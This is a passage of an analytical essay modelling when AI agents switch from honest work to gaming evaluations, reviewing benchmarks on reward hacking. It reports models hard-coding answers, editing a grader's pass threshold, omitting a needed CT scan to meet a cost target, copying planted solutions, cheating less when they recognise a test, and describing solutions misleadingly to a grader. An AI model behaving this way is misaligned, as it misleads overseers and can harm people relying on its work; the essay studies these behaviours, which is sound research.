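Suppose an agent of ability 12 has separate quadratic costs, every point earns a reward, and finding the exploit has a cost of 2. At a reward of 1 per point, gaming would add 1.5 to the agent's payoff, which is less than the cost of finding the exploit. The evaluator then temporarily doubles the reward. Gaming would now add 6, so the agent finds the exploit.

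| Stage | Reward per point | Improvement | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 3.5 | 0 |
| During | 2 | 6.9 | 6 |
| After | 1 | 3.5 | 3 |

When the reward returns to 1, improvement goes back to its old level but gaming doesn't. Economists call this lasting effect hysteresis. The same can happen with ability. An agent that finds the exploit at A = 20 and then has its resources cut to A = 10 still does 2.5 units of gaming, though a newcomer of ability 10 would do none.

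Gaming is also harder to deter once the agent has found an exploit. For an agent of ability 20, the exploit is worth 2.5 before subtracting the effort of the search. A penalty of about 0.11 per unit of gaming lowers this to just under 2, which is enough to keep the agent from finding it. If the agent already knows the exploit, the same penalty only reduces gaming from 5 units to about 4.5. Stopping it completely would take a penalty of 1 per unit, equal to the whole reward for a point. An evaluator who can close the loophole does better, because the agent then has to search for a new one.

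This prediction holds only if the agent does not plan far ahead. If the agent of ability 12 had expected ten rounds at the ordinary reward, the exploit would have been worth 15 in total, and the agent would have searched for it at the start. Gaming would then have begun without any temporary rise in the reward. An agent can also find an exploit by accident and keep using it without ever having searched. In either case, the agent has to retain what it found. An AI system that starts each task afresh would have to find the exploit again every time, unless its training or saved notes preserved it.

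Reusing a trick also changes who games around a pass mark. In Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model, gaming costs the same every time. But if most of the 0.2 in the numerical case were the cost of finding the trick, using it again might cost only 0.05. With improvement still at 0.3, first-time candidates would game only from 58 to 60, while candidates who already knew the trick would game from 41 to 45 and from 55 to 60. The second group includes people who were too weak to try anything the first time and people who would otherwise have improved.

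## Many tasks, many agents and feedback between them

The models so far describe one agent on one task, but testers usually report how often agents game across many tasks. That overall rate can rise smoothly with ability even if every agent switches abruptly on every task. Conversely, agents that would each change gradually on their own can switch abruptly when they affect one another.

### How an average hides sharp switches

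If unit costs are constant on every task, an agent switches completely from improvement to gaming at each task's crossing point. Its overall gaming rate at ability A is then the fraction of tasks with a crossing point below A.

For example, suppose the natural logarithms of the crossing points are normally distributed with mean ln 16 and standard deviation 1. For an agent of ability A = 4, ln A is 1.39 standard deviations below the mean, so the agent games 8% of the tasks. That share rises to 50% at A = 16 and 92% at A = 64. The rise is gradual even though the agent games each task either fully or not at all.

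The tasks don't have to differ much for this to happen. Since A* = (k·a/b)^(1/(n−m)), the standard deviation of ln A* is that of ln k divided by n−m. In the running example n−m is 0.5, so k only needs to vary by a factor of about 1.6 either side of 4, from 2.4 to 6.6. If n−m were 0.1, the same variation in k would stretch the rise from 8% to 92% over a million-fold range of ability.

Averaging over agents has the same effect if agents with the same A have different crossing points, for instance because they differ in gaming ability. But a thousand copies of one AI model working on the same task share a crossing point, so they would switch together.

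An average over tasks can hide the switches completely. Suppose half the tasks switch from improvement to gaming as ability rises, the other half switch from gaming to improvement, and both halves have the same distribution of crossing points. The overall gaming rate is then 50% at every ability level, although a very weak agent and a very strong one game opposite halves of the tasks.

Hacking rates vary widely between tasks in practice. *BaitBench* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in three kinds of machine-learning task and found hacking rates of 82.5%, 72.5% and 16.3%, which average 57.1%. Researchers have also used averaging to explain why AI capabilities grow smoothly. According to *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that neural networks learn discrete skills one after another, while their overall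 performance improves smoothly.

### Two explanations of the same curve

An overall rate also rises smoothly if the agent mixes improvement and gaming within every task. If every task has rising effort costs, a crossing point of 16 and a steepness of 1.7, gaming's share of effort is

1/(1 + (16/A)^1.7)

| Ability (A) | Sharp switches with a spread of crossing points | Gradual mix within every task |
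|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 8% | 9% |
| 8 | 24% | 24% |
| 16 | 50% | 50% |
| 64 | 92% | 91% |

The two curves are never more than one percentage point apart, and even this small difference depends on the logarithms of the crossing points being normally distributed. If they instead follow a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails, and have a standard deviation of 1.07, the two curves are identical, and more data on the average would not help distinguish them.

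Both explanations can also be partly true. If the agent mixes with a steepness of 1.7 on each task and the crossing points are spread out as before, an agent of ability 4 does about 16% gaming overall. The overall curve is then flatter than the curve for any single task.

To tell the explanations apart, a tester has to repeat runs on individual tasks and look at what happens within each run. Suppose an agent of ability 4 attempts each of 100 tasks twice. The table also includes the possibility that the agent games either all of a run or none of it, with the same probability on every task.

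| Explanation | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp switches | games 8 tasks completely | games the same 8 tasks |
| Gradual mix | puts 9% of its effort into gaming on every task | does the same again |
| Equal chance | games about 9 tasks completely | games about 9 tasks, mostly different ones |

A tester who records only whether a run contains any gaming would measure a gaming rate of 100% for the gradual mix, although 91% of the effort is honest.

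The equal-chance case has a parallel in how AI models learn. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared networks of the same size from different training runs. The results could form two groups, one that had learned a task and one that had not, so a mean would describe neither. The distribution of results still changed continuously with size.

Toxicologists face the same problem when a higher dose kills more fish. Each fish may have its own fixed tolerance, or all of them may have the same chance of dying. In *A Method to Predict and Understand Fish Survival under Dynamic Chemical Stress*, Ashauer, Thorbek and colleagues (2013) imagine a dose that kills 50 of 100 fish. After the survivors have fully recovered, the same dose would kill none of them if tolerances are fixed, and 25 if all fish have the same chance of dying. Ashauer and colleagues think the truth is probably somewhere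 in between.

The test is harder to interpret if the first dose has lasting effects. Sowa, Bednarska and Laskowski gave beetles repeated doses of insecticide and concluded that individual tolerance explained the deaths. Ashauer (2024) replied in *Correspondence on "Mortality Pattern of Poecilus cupreus Beetles"* that either account can fit the same data, though fixed tolerances generally require the poison or the damage to last longer. Sowa and colleagues (2024) kept to their conclusion in *Rebuttal to Correspondence*. AI testers can avoid this complication by starting every run afresh, with no saved notes or further training between runs.

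Some experiments on AI models come close to the necessary design. *Coding or Cheating?* by Gui (2026) ran coding models three times on each of 20 difficult tasks, after removing the answers from the environment. The models typically began with honest work and started searching for an existing solution when they got stuck. A run that contains both is therefore weak evidence for a gradual mix, because the model may have switched completely partway through. The published results pool each model's three runs on a task, so they don't show whether the model hacked that task every time, but the run records Gui has released could show this.

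*Hack-Verifiable Environments* tested each model ten times at each of five difficulty levels in three games. Cheating in five of ten runs on an identical puzzle would be evidence against a fixed crossing point. But if each run used a new puzzle, each would be a different task, and the same result could come from a sharp switch in each task. The experiment also varied game difficulty rather than model ability.

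Testers also need models with closely spaced abilities. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) points out that a steep but smooth curve can look like a jump when there are only five models across many orders of magnitude. With more data points, it found smooth S-curves on four tasks that earlier work had labelled "emergent". In the example with a steepness of 1.7, testing models at abilities 8, 16 and 32 would be enough, since gaming would rise from 24% to 76% of effort on a single task. With a steepness of 50, the abilities would have to be only a few percent apart, which a tester might achieve by varying how long a single model reasons.

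### When agents affect one another

An agent's best choice may depend on how much other agents are gaming. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, studies an economy of many identical firms. Each firm has computing capacity B, and its AI agent divides this into u units of useful work and x units of an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without delivering the software. The agent maximises

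s·Π(u) + ψ·ln(1 + x/x₀)

Here Π(u) is the firm's profit, and s is the share of profit that the firm expects to keep, allowing for a possible disaster that hits all firms. The second term is the agent's proxy score, which the firm's owner doesn't value. ψ is how much the agent cares about this score, and x₀ determines how quickly the score's returns to x diminish. When x = x₀, another unit of x adds half as much to the score as the first.

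If the agent diverts any capacity, its best choice satisfies the first-order condition

s·Π′(u) = ψ/(x₀ + x)

The left side is the expected profit lost by diverting one more unit of capacity from useful work, and the right side is the gain in proxy score. The agent never diverts all its capacity, because the value of keeping a unit for useful work rises without limit as the capacity left for that work approaches zero.

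Prices restrain diversion through wages. When all agents do less useful work, firms want fewer workers, so wages fall, and cheaper labour makes the remaining useful capacity more profitable. In Pinter's main example, if one firm's agent halves its useful work, the next unit of useful work becomes 59% more valuable to that firm. If every agent does this, wages also fall, and the increase is 74%.

The common risk encourages diversion. Pinter assumes that total diversion X makes a disaster more likely, for example because an agent's unauthorised actions disrupt systems that other firms use. A disaster destroys income, but the agent keeps its proxy score. As the risk rises, s falls and useful work becomes less attractive to the agent. If a disaster reduced the proxy score in the same proportion as profit, the risk would no longer make useful work less attractive, although diversion would still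 make disasters more likely.

With a fixed risk, there is only one equilibrium, a level of diversion at which no agent wants to change its choice. As diversion increases, the left side of the first-order condition rises because useful work becomes scarcer, and the right side falls because returns to the proxy score diminish, so the two sides can be equal at only one level of diversion. When s depends on total diversion, the left side can fall over some range, so there may be several such levels.

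Pinter gives an example with three equilibria, in which B = 1, ψ = 0.023, x₀ = 0.1 and the probability of a disaster is 1 − e^(−5X).

| Share of capacity diverted | Probability of a disaster | Output before any disaster, compared with no diversion |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 99% |
| 35% | 83% | 92% |
| 87% | 99% | 66% |

Agents would divert 3% of capacity if the risk were fixed at 14%, and 87% if it were fixed at 99%. When the risk depends on diversion, both outcomes are possible because each of these levels of diversion creates the risk that makes it worthwhile. The middle equilibrium, at 35% diversion, is unstable because if agents expect slightly more diversion than that, they divert even more than they expected.

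This example assumes a disaster that destroys 99% of output. Pinter proves that there is only one equilibrium if

ξ·(1 − ρ)·(B + x₀)/(4·(1 − γ)) < 1

where ξ is how strongly diversion raises the risk (5 in the example), ρ is the fraction of output that survives a disaster, and γ is the percentage by which output rises when useful capacity rises by one percent (0.2 in the example). The expression equals 1.7 in the example, but would be 0.86 if half of output survived. Several equilibria therefore require a severe disaster, a strong link between diversion and risk, or a lot of capacity.

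### What happens when capacity grows

Computing capacity is the closest counterpart to the effort budget in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model. Pinter proves that a larger capacity increases both useful work and diversion when the risk is fixed. At the equilibrium with 3% diversion, 90% of a small addition to capacity would go into useful work if the risk stayed fixed, but 77% does once the risk responds to diversion. At the equilibrium with 87% diversion, each added unit of capacity increases diversion by 1.4 units, so useful work falls.

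Larger changes in capacity can produce both an onset and a jump. The table shows Pinter's example at different capacities, with everything else held fixed. It omits the unstable equilibrium.

| Capacity (B) | Share diverted, low equilibrium | Share diverted, high equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0% | none |
| 0.9 | 1% | 77% |
| 1.0 | 3% | 87% |
| 1.1 | 5% | 91% |
| 1.3 | none | 93% |

Suppose capacity grows slowly and agents expect others to keep behaving roughly as before. Diversion starts at a capacity of 0.84 and rises smoothly to 12% at about 1.20, where the low equilibrium disappears. It then jumps to 92%, and output falls by almost 40%. Reducing capacity to 1.1 would not reverse the jump, because the high equilibrium persists until capacity drops below 0.88. Pinter's model doesn't describe how expectations adjust, so this path is only one possibility.

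Each agent's choice still changes continuously with its own capacity and the risk it expects. A tester who studied one agent while holding the others' behaviour fixed would see only this smooth response and could miss the jump.

Pinter also asks whether firms choose the right capacity. Each firm takes wages and the common risk as given when it buys capacity, but when all firms expand, wages rise and agents divert more. That raises the risk, which encourages more diversion. In the one-sector model, a small cut in capacity by all firms would therefore make people better off if agents already divert some capacity and the equilibrium is stable.

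This result can reverse when there are two sectors. If firms that make consumer devices get more capacity, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. Agents at software firms then return some of their capacity to useful work. In Pinter's example, total diversion falls slightly and people are better off. Pinter tried 27 sets of weights on the proxy scores. Expanding the second sector helped in 25 cases, but total diversion fell in only 14 of them. The reversal also disappears if buyers can easily substitute one good for the other.

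Many firms may also use AI agents that share a single controller. Such a controller would take into account that diversion lowers its clients' wage bills, which makes diversion more attractive, but also that it endangers the profits of all its clients. Pinter finds that putting more firms under one controller can increase or reduce diversion, depending on which effect is stronger.

### Asking language models for the numbers

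To gauge realistic values, Pinter asked four language models, three times each, about a hypothetical economy of 10,000 software firms. The models estimated how much capacity agents would divert without a common risk, how likely a disaster would be if agents diverted 10%, and how much income would survive it. Each set of central estimates gave a single equilibrium, with diversion between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity and a disaster probability between 0.1% and 1.3%. The common risk added at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion.

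This is very weak evidence that actual diversion is low. The language models were asked to estimate diversion without a common risk, and their answers of 1% to 6.5% largely determined the result. Their answers also differed on what counted as diversion. Pinter could not verify the exact model versions, and some later responses mentioned earlier messages even though each was supposed to come from a fresh chat. The twelve answers came from four language models, so they are far from twelve independent measurements.

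The less central answers were more worrying. Two of the 36 scenarios from the language models implied disaster probabilities of about 68% and 83%, though each still had one equilibrium. Pinter also got three equilibria by combining values from the ranges given in one response, but none of the models' own scenarios used that combination. The exercise shows that feedback adds little if diversion and risk are both as low as the central answers suggest.

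### If the agent does not value profit

Most of Pinter's conclusions depend on the agent valuing profit as well as its proxy score. An agent that valued only the proxy score would divert all its capacity, however small the added score. Wages would not reduce this diversion and the common risk would not increase it, since both work by changing the value of profit to the agent. There would be no onset of diversion and no choice between equilibria. Diversion would still harm other firms by making a disaster more likely, and greater capacity would increase that harm.

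Caring less about profit has the same effect on the agent's choice as caring more about the proxy score. In the example with B = 1, the low equilibrium disappears when ψ rises from 0.023 to just above 0.027. Reducing the agent's weight on profit by about 15% would also eliminate it.

Pinter suggests that an agent might value a firm's revenue because that revenue funds its computing budget. A coding agent whose training rewards only passing tests may have no such reason to value revenue. To apply the model to that agent, a developer would have to show that something else makes useful work valuable to it, and that this value falls when other agents game more.

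## Comparisons of AI models of different ability

If ability affects how much an agent games, AI models of different ability should game to different degrees on the same tasks. Five recent benchmarks allow this comparison, although they define gaming differently and most measure ability only roughly. Two of them, one by Gabor and colleagues and one by Zhao and colleagues, are programming benchmarks.

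*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks such as searching server logs or speeding up a program. The models could also find answers in leftover files, skip required steps or alter the scoring code. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) put each task's solution and tests in a folder called "admin" and recorded whenever an agent opened them. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) gave agents workplace tasks with a performance target. In one task, the agent has to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but the database contains only 30. The agent can report the shortfall or change the lab results of ineligible patients.

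| Study | Tasks | What counts as gaming | Measure of ability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor and colleagues | 154 contest programming problems | hard-coding answers or altering tests | share of problems solved | less gaming by abler Anthropic reasoning models |
| Zhao and colleagues | 30 programs to write from scratch | visible minus hidden pass rate | score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam | smaller gaps for abler models |
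| Thaman | 4 families of six-step tasks | six kinds of exploit found in logs | success rate on the tasks | 0% to 13.9%, no common trend |
| Roth and colleagues | 89 command-line tasks | opening the planted solution or tests | none | 23% to 48% without a warning |
| Li and colleagues | 40 workplace scenarios, each in two wordings | intentional violations, as scored by AI judges | model size and generation | 0% to 62.8%, both directions |

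### Does gaming rise or fall with ability?

Gabor and colleagues ran ten models with the same tools. Hacking declined among Anthropic's reasoning models, but the ten models together followed no single trend. Claude Sonnet 3.7 hacked unusually often on ordinary problems, but on problems whose tests rejected some correct answers, o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked more than it did.

Some of the decline may come from how the benchmark works, because a model that solves a problem honestly has no reason to hack it. Gabor and colleagues also tested commercial coding agents on 145 problems with sound tests. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, hard-coded answers on one problem, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, did so on three. But Codex solved 112 problems honestly and Claude Code only 61. Among the problems each agent didn't solve honestly, Codex hard-coded answers on 1 of 33 (about 3%) and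 Claude Code on 3 of 84 (about 4%). Counting only these problems removes almost all of the threefold difference, though the counts are tiny.

A broader definition of gaming changes the comparison again. Claude Code often wrote what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions, such as a program that solves small cases and returns a fixed answer for large ones. If these count as gaming, Claude Code gamed 33 of its 84 remaining problems and Codex gamed 2 of its 33.

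The smaller gaps of the stronger models in Zhao and colleagues' study are weak evidence about gaming, because the researchers found few deliberate exploits when they inspected the programs. More often, an agent had written each feature separately and the features failed when combined, which is why one database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Claude Opus 4.6, although a strong model, had gaps of 43 to 48 points when the researchers ran it in Claude Code to compare ways of organising the agent's search.

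The direction of Thaman's results differs by developer. The table lists three developers' models in order of success rate on the tasks, with results for a harder version of each task.

| Model | Success | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
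| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Exploits mostly become more common as success increases among OpenAI's models, while among Anthropic's they become more common and then disappear. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success and exploit rate is about 0.26, so success accounts for about 7% of the variation. Success is also an imperfect measure of ability, because a run can count as correct even if the agent copied the answer.

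Small differences between these rates deserve little weight. Thaman reports testing each model on ten instances of each task family, with six steps per instance, so a single exploit would be 1.7% of the steps in a family. But some reported family rates are as low as 0.3%, so the rates must be weighted or come from more runs.

### Size within a model family

Models from one family share more of their training than models from different developers, so comparing a family's smaller and larger models comes closer to isolating the effect of ability. Li and colleagues compared two such pairs. In OpenAI's gpt-oss family, the violation rate rose from 28.8% for the 20-billion-parameter model to 36.2% for the 120-billion-parameter model. In Alibaba's Qwen3.6 family, it fell from 43.8% for the 27-billion-parameter model to 28.8% for the much larger Max-Preview.

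The improvement is better supported than the deterioration. Each pair of models faced the same 80 tasks. Only the larger gpt-oss model violated a constraint in 10 of them, and only the smaller one in 4. If size made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time. The corresponding numbers for Qwen were 1 and 13, which chance would produce only about 0.2% of the time. (This treats the 80 tasks as independent, although they are 40 scenarios in two wordings.)

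Even if the gpt-oss result is partly chance, individual runs show how ability can lead to more gaming. In one scenario, an agent grades students, and at least 85% of them have to pass. The smaller model ran the grading script, got a pass rate of 71% and stopped without looking for an exploit. The larger model read the script, found the setting for the pass threshold and tried other values until the script reported that everyone had passed.

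The Qwen models had to choose tests for a patient with severe abdominal pain and fever, and aim to spend no more than $500. The smaller model met the target by leaving out a CT scan. The larger one recognised a possible surgical emergency, ordered the scan and accepted a bad score for cost. Both could see how to meet the target, so they differed in whether they would put the patient at risk to do it.

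In scenarios like these, honest work cannot reach the target, so the unit costs of honest work and gaming never cross. The agent can only game the target or miss it. Greater ability can make gaming more likely by making exploits easier to find, or less likely by making the harm easier to see. The cost model does not determine which effect is larger.

Li and colleagues compared nine pairs of successive models. The newer model had a lower violation rate in five pairs and a higher one in four. Only two changes were clearly larger than sampling error, and both were increases. The rate rose from 40.0% with Grok 4.1 to 62.8% with Grok 4.20, and from 6.3% with GPT-5.1 to 21.2% with GPT-5.5.

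### Harder tasks bring more gaming

Results across the benchmarks are much more consistent for task difficulty than for ability. Thaman's hard tasks have more data, more decoys and tighter time and memory limits than the standard ones, but the same exploits. A typical successful honest run took 23 tool calls (commands or other actions by the agent) on the hard tasks and 12 on the standard ones. All 13 models had a higher exploit rate on the hard tasks, including the two that had shown no exploits on the standard ones.

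For the seven models with the highest rates, the odds of an exploit rose by a factor of 1.8 to 2.2, close to the increase in honest work. In the gradual-mix formula, if the curvature p is 2, doubling the cost of improvement doubles the ratio of gaming to improvement. These results don't give an estimate of p, however, because the exploit rate counts runs rather than shares of effort, and an agent that switches sharply at a different point on each task could produce the same increase.

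Roth and colleagues sorted tasks by how long models took to solve them honestly, and found more hacking on tasks that took longer. This could be partly because longer runs give an agent more time to find the folder. But half of the first hacks happened in the first quarter of a run, so many agents seem to have opened the folder while looking around rather than after a long struggle. The agents in Gui's experiment typically searched only when they got stuck, but Gui had removed the answers, whereas Roth and colleagues had made them very easy to find.

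Two further results fit the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues found that the worst gaps (the 90th percentile) grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Gabor and colleagues saw Codex hard-code answers four times, Claude Code three times and Google's Gemini CLI twice on the nine problems whose tests rejected some correct answers. On the other problems, none of the three did so more than about 2% of the time.

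Suppose a task of difficulty D takes D times as much honest work as a task of difficulty 1, while the exploit takes the same effort on every task. If ability favours honest work, with c_I = D/A and c_G = 0.25·A^(−1/2), improving takes less effort than gaming whenever D is below √A/4. In the running example, where ability favours gaming, c_I = D·A^(−1/2) and c_G = 4/A, so improving takes less effort whenever D is below 4/√A.

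| Ability (A) | Hardest task done honestly if ability favours honest work | Hardest task done honestly if ability favours gaming |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 64 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 256 | 4 | 0.25 |

Every agent in the table does the easier tasks honestly and games the harder ones, so finding more gaming on harder tasks gives no evidence about which cost falls faster with ability. The two columns differ only in whether the difficulty at which agents start gaming rises or falls as ability increases.

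The decline among Anthropic's models fits the middle column, in which improvement becomes easier than gaming first on easy tasks and then on harder ones. On a fixed set of tasks, gaming disappears from the easiest tasks first. Hacking could move to harder tasks in the same way, a possibility that Gabor and colleagues could not rule out. If developers double the difficulty of the work every time ability quadruples, the share of tasks that the agent games does not fall. OpenAI's models in Thaman's table look more like the right-hand column, but their training changed along with their ability.

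### Sudden or gradual?

None of these comparisons has enough models to show the shape of the relationship. The largest step among OpenAI's models in Thaman's table is from GPT-4o to o3-mini, where the exploit rate rises from 0.9% to 7.1% while success rises by only three points. That could be a jump, but o3-mini is also the first model in the series that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, while GPT-4o is an ordinary chat model. The overall rates can't show whether the switch is sharp, because an average over tasks can hide a sharp switch on each task.

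Thaman found that exploits rose sharply as tasks got longer. They were uncommon when agents had to complete a chain of up to four steps, and much more frequent in chains of five or more. Thaman interprets the rise as a change in incentives at the fifth step, which is the first whose result the agent cannot check. However, the average rate for five-step chains was 8.1%, and each model attempted five of them, which implies only about five exploits in 65 chains. The rise also concerns task length rather than the agent's ability.

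The clearest switch comes from a single program. Before the agent produced the lookup table that Zhao and colleagues found in place of a compiler, it had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The lookup table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests, so it discarded the compiler. The score almost doubled while true quality fell to zero, an example of the jump that occurs when an exploit completely replaces honest work. The switch came after further search, with the agent's ability unchanged.

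### The newest models

For the latest models, the evidence comes mostly from their developers and from quick outside tests, and it mostly shows less gaming. *Reward Hacking*, a web page, summarizes Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which is the developer's report on the model's abilities and risks. The page reports that Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of coding problems that had no honest solution, compared with 45.0% for the earlier Opus 4.6. When the prompt told the models not to hack, the rates were 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6.

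OpenAI reports a larger change on a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in normal use, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. OpenAI designed the test after an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. Exceeding an authorised target overlaps with gaming but is not identical to it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

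An outside test of Claude Fable 5.2 shows why that warning matters. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports results from HoneyBench, an unfinished benchmark that offers agents planted shortcuts. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average, mostly in two environments. The next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30%. This looks like another case of gaming falling with ability, because Fable 5.2 appears to be the more capable model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports gains in coding and reasoning over Fable 5.1, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 puts that model roughly level with Fable 5.1 on many evaluations.

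But peralice also added one line to the prompt in an environment where Fable 5.2 did cheat, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also exploited weaknesses in an ordinary coding task that contained no planted shortcut. peralice describes these as tentative results from a few days of work. They suggest that some of Fable 5.2's improvement on HoneyBench comes from recognising an obvious test.

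Models seem to be recognising tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects Anthropic's figures on how often a model internally treated an audit as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. The share was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the same underlying model as Fable 5.2), 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little indication of how much this changes the model's behaviour. In the cost model, an agent that recognises a test may expect a penalty for gaming there that it would not expect elsewhere. As ability rises, its gaming rate could then fall in tests but stay the same or rise in ordinary use.

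### Other explanations for the differences

Some developers are better than others at training models not to game. Opus 4.5 and o3 have almost the same success rate in Thaman's table, but their exploit rates are 0% and 11.8%. DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero are easier to compare because they share an architecture and the same initial training on text. V3 then learned mainly from example answers, while R1-Zero learned from rewards. R1-Zero's success rate was only 3.4 percentage points higher, but it exploited the tasks 23 times as often overall, and far more often in each of the four task families. Because all of their later training differed, Thaman treats the result as strong evidence that exploiting tasks is associated with training by reward, not as proof that reward alone caused it. Experiments that change one part of training at a time can better separate the possible causes.

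A model's willingness to game can also change without any training. In tests by Roth and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of runs with no warning, in 15.9% after a general request to avoid unintended solutions, and never after an instruction not to open solution or test files. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them more often after the general request (59.8%) than without it (47.7%), and still did so in 16.3% of runs when the prompt forbade reading the folder. These prompt changes didn't make the models more skilled, but they changed the rates by more than the differences between most of the models.

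Part of this effect may come from uncertainty about what is allowed. A note in the folder described its contents but did not forbid opening it. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the reference solution, told the user it had done so and offered to redo the task without it. Roth and colleagues count this as a hack, though many users would distinguish it from secret copying.

The available exploits also matter. Roth and colleagues ran four of their five models on two other benchmarks. The models hacked 78% to 100% of the tasks on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and no model can pass honestly, but at most 2% on the benchmark of Gabor and colleagues. GLM-5.2 hacked most often of the four on Roth and colleagues' own tasks and least often on ImpossibleBench, so a ranking by "tendency to game" on one benchmark may not hold on another.

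Violation rates can differ widely even between similar tasks. Li and colleagues had agents check whether experimental data met a statistical threshold and then report the result. Agents committed violations in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, and in 4.5% when it was for renewing a research grant.

Test conditions vary between models even within one study. For instance, Gabor and colleagues ran GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and GPT-5.5 with medium effort. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* finds that differences in protocols, judges and the number of attempts also make comparisons across organisations difficult.

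More capable models may also game in ways that testers miss. Suppose a weak model and a strong one both game 20% of tasks, but a checker catches 90% of the weak model's cases and 40% of the strong one's. The measured rates would be 18% and 8%, so gaming would appear to fall by more than half. The file monitor used by Roth and colleagues avoids false alarms but detects only the planted exploits, so they describe their rates as lower bounds. Thaman checked 50 runs that the automatic rules had not flagged and found no missed exploits, which is reassuring for these models but less so for future models with new exploits.

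Fable 5.2 has already come close to defeating such a check. peralice at first thought several of the grader's warnings were false alarms, because the model's description of its solutions seemed innocent. But the numbers in the description differed slightly from those in the code, enough to change what the solution did.

### The missing cost curves

None of these studies measures how the costs of improvement and gaming change with ability. They record how often models game, which also depends on whether the model is willing to game, whether it finds an exploit and whether the tester notices. Thaman comes closest, by counting tool calls. In one step of the log task, the agent must pick out the records that match certain conditions. Doing this honestly takes about eight calls, but o3 once found a file with the answers and copied them in two calls.

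If effort, measured in tool calls, were the only factor, o3 should have taken shortcuts like this almost every time, but its exploit rate on the log tasks was 13.2%. Either it usually failed to find the shortcut, or something other than effort held it back. Better search in a more capable model would remove the first obstacle but not necessarily the second, so the two explanations lead to different forecasts.

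A tester could measure the two curves by running several models from one family on the same tasks under two conditions. In one, the tester would ask for an honest solution in an environment with no exploits, and in the other, the tester would explicitly permit the models to exploit the scoring. The effort per point, measured in tool calls or computation, would give estimates of c_I and c_G for each model, and the slopes of these estimates against ability would give m and n. Explicit permission would remove most of the unwillingness to cheat, so the tester could then compare these estimates with what the same models do without permission.

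## Experiments that change the payoff to honest work or gaming

The models in those comparisons differ in much more than ability. A cleaner test changes one thing at a time, such as the size of an agent, the difficulty of its task or the reward for a hack. Such experiments come closer to comparative statics, but most vary the payoffs rather than ability.

### Larger networks in simulated tasks

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied ability directly. They trained agents by reinforcement learning in four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment for a diabetic patient and the Atari game Riverraid. Each agent learned from a proxy, a reward that resembled the true goal but left something out or weighted it wrongly. For each of nine proxies, they changed the number of parameters in the agent's network by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

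In one traffic task, the true goal was a short average journey, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks let the cars they controlled merge onto the main road, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped those cars before they could merge. The average speed rose because most cars were on the main road and could drive faster, but the stopped cars made the average journey longer.

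The true reward fell as the networks grew for five of the nine proxies, abruptly in four of them. Three of the abrupt falls were in the traffic task and one in the epidemic task, where larger networks imposed restrictions earlier. The early restrictions kept both infections and restrictions low on average, but the proxy left out the political damage they caused. This is closer to neglect than to gaming, since the early restrictions did protect people. The fifth fall was gradual and came in the insulin task, where larger networks lowered the patient's medical risk but made the treatment more expensive.

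Pan and colleagues varied other kinds of ability as a check. Finer control over the cars' acceleration lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same. In Riverraid, longer training raised both rewards at first and then lowered the true reward.

These results are close to what the cost models describe, because each network could learn its own response to the same reward. But a network does not expend effort as a student does. Its size limits which strategies it can learn, so a sudden fall may come from a hard limit on finding the exploit rather than from two unit costs crossing.

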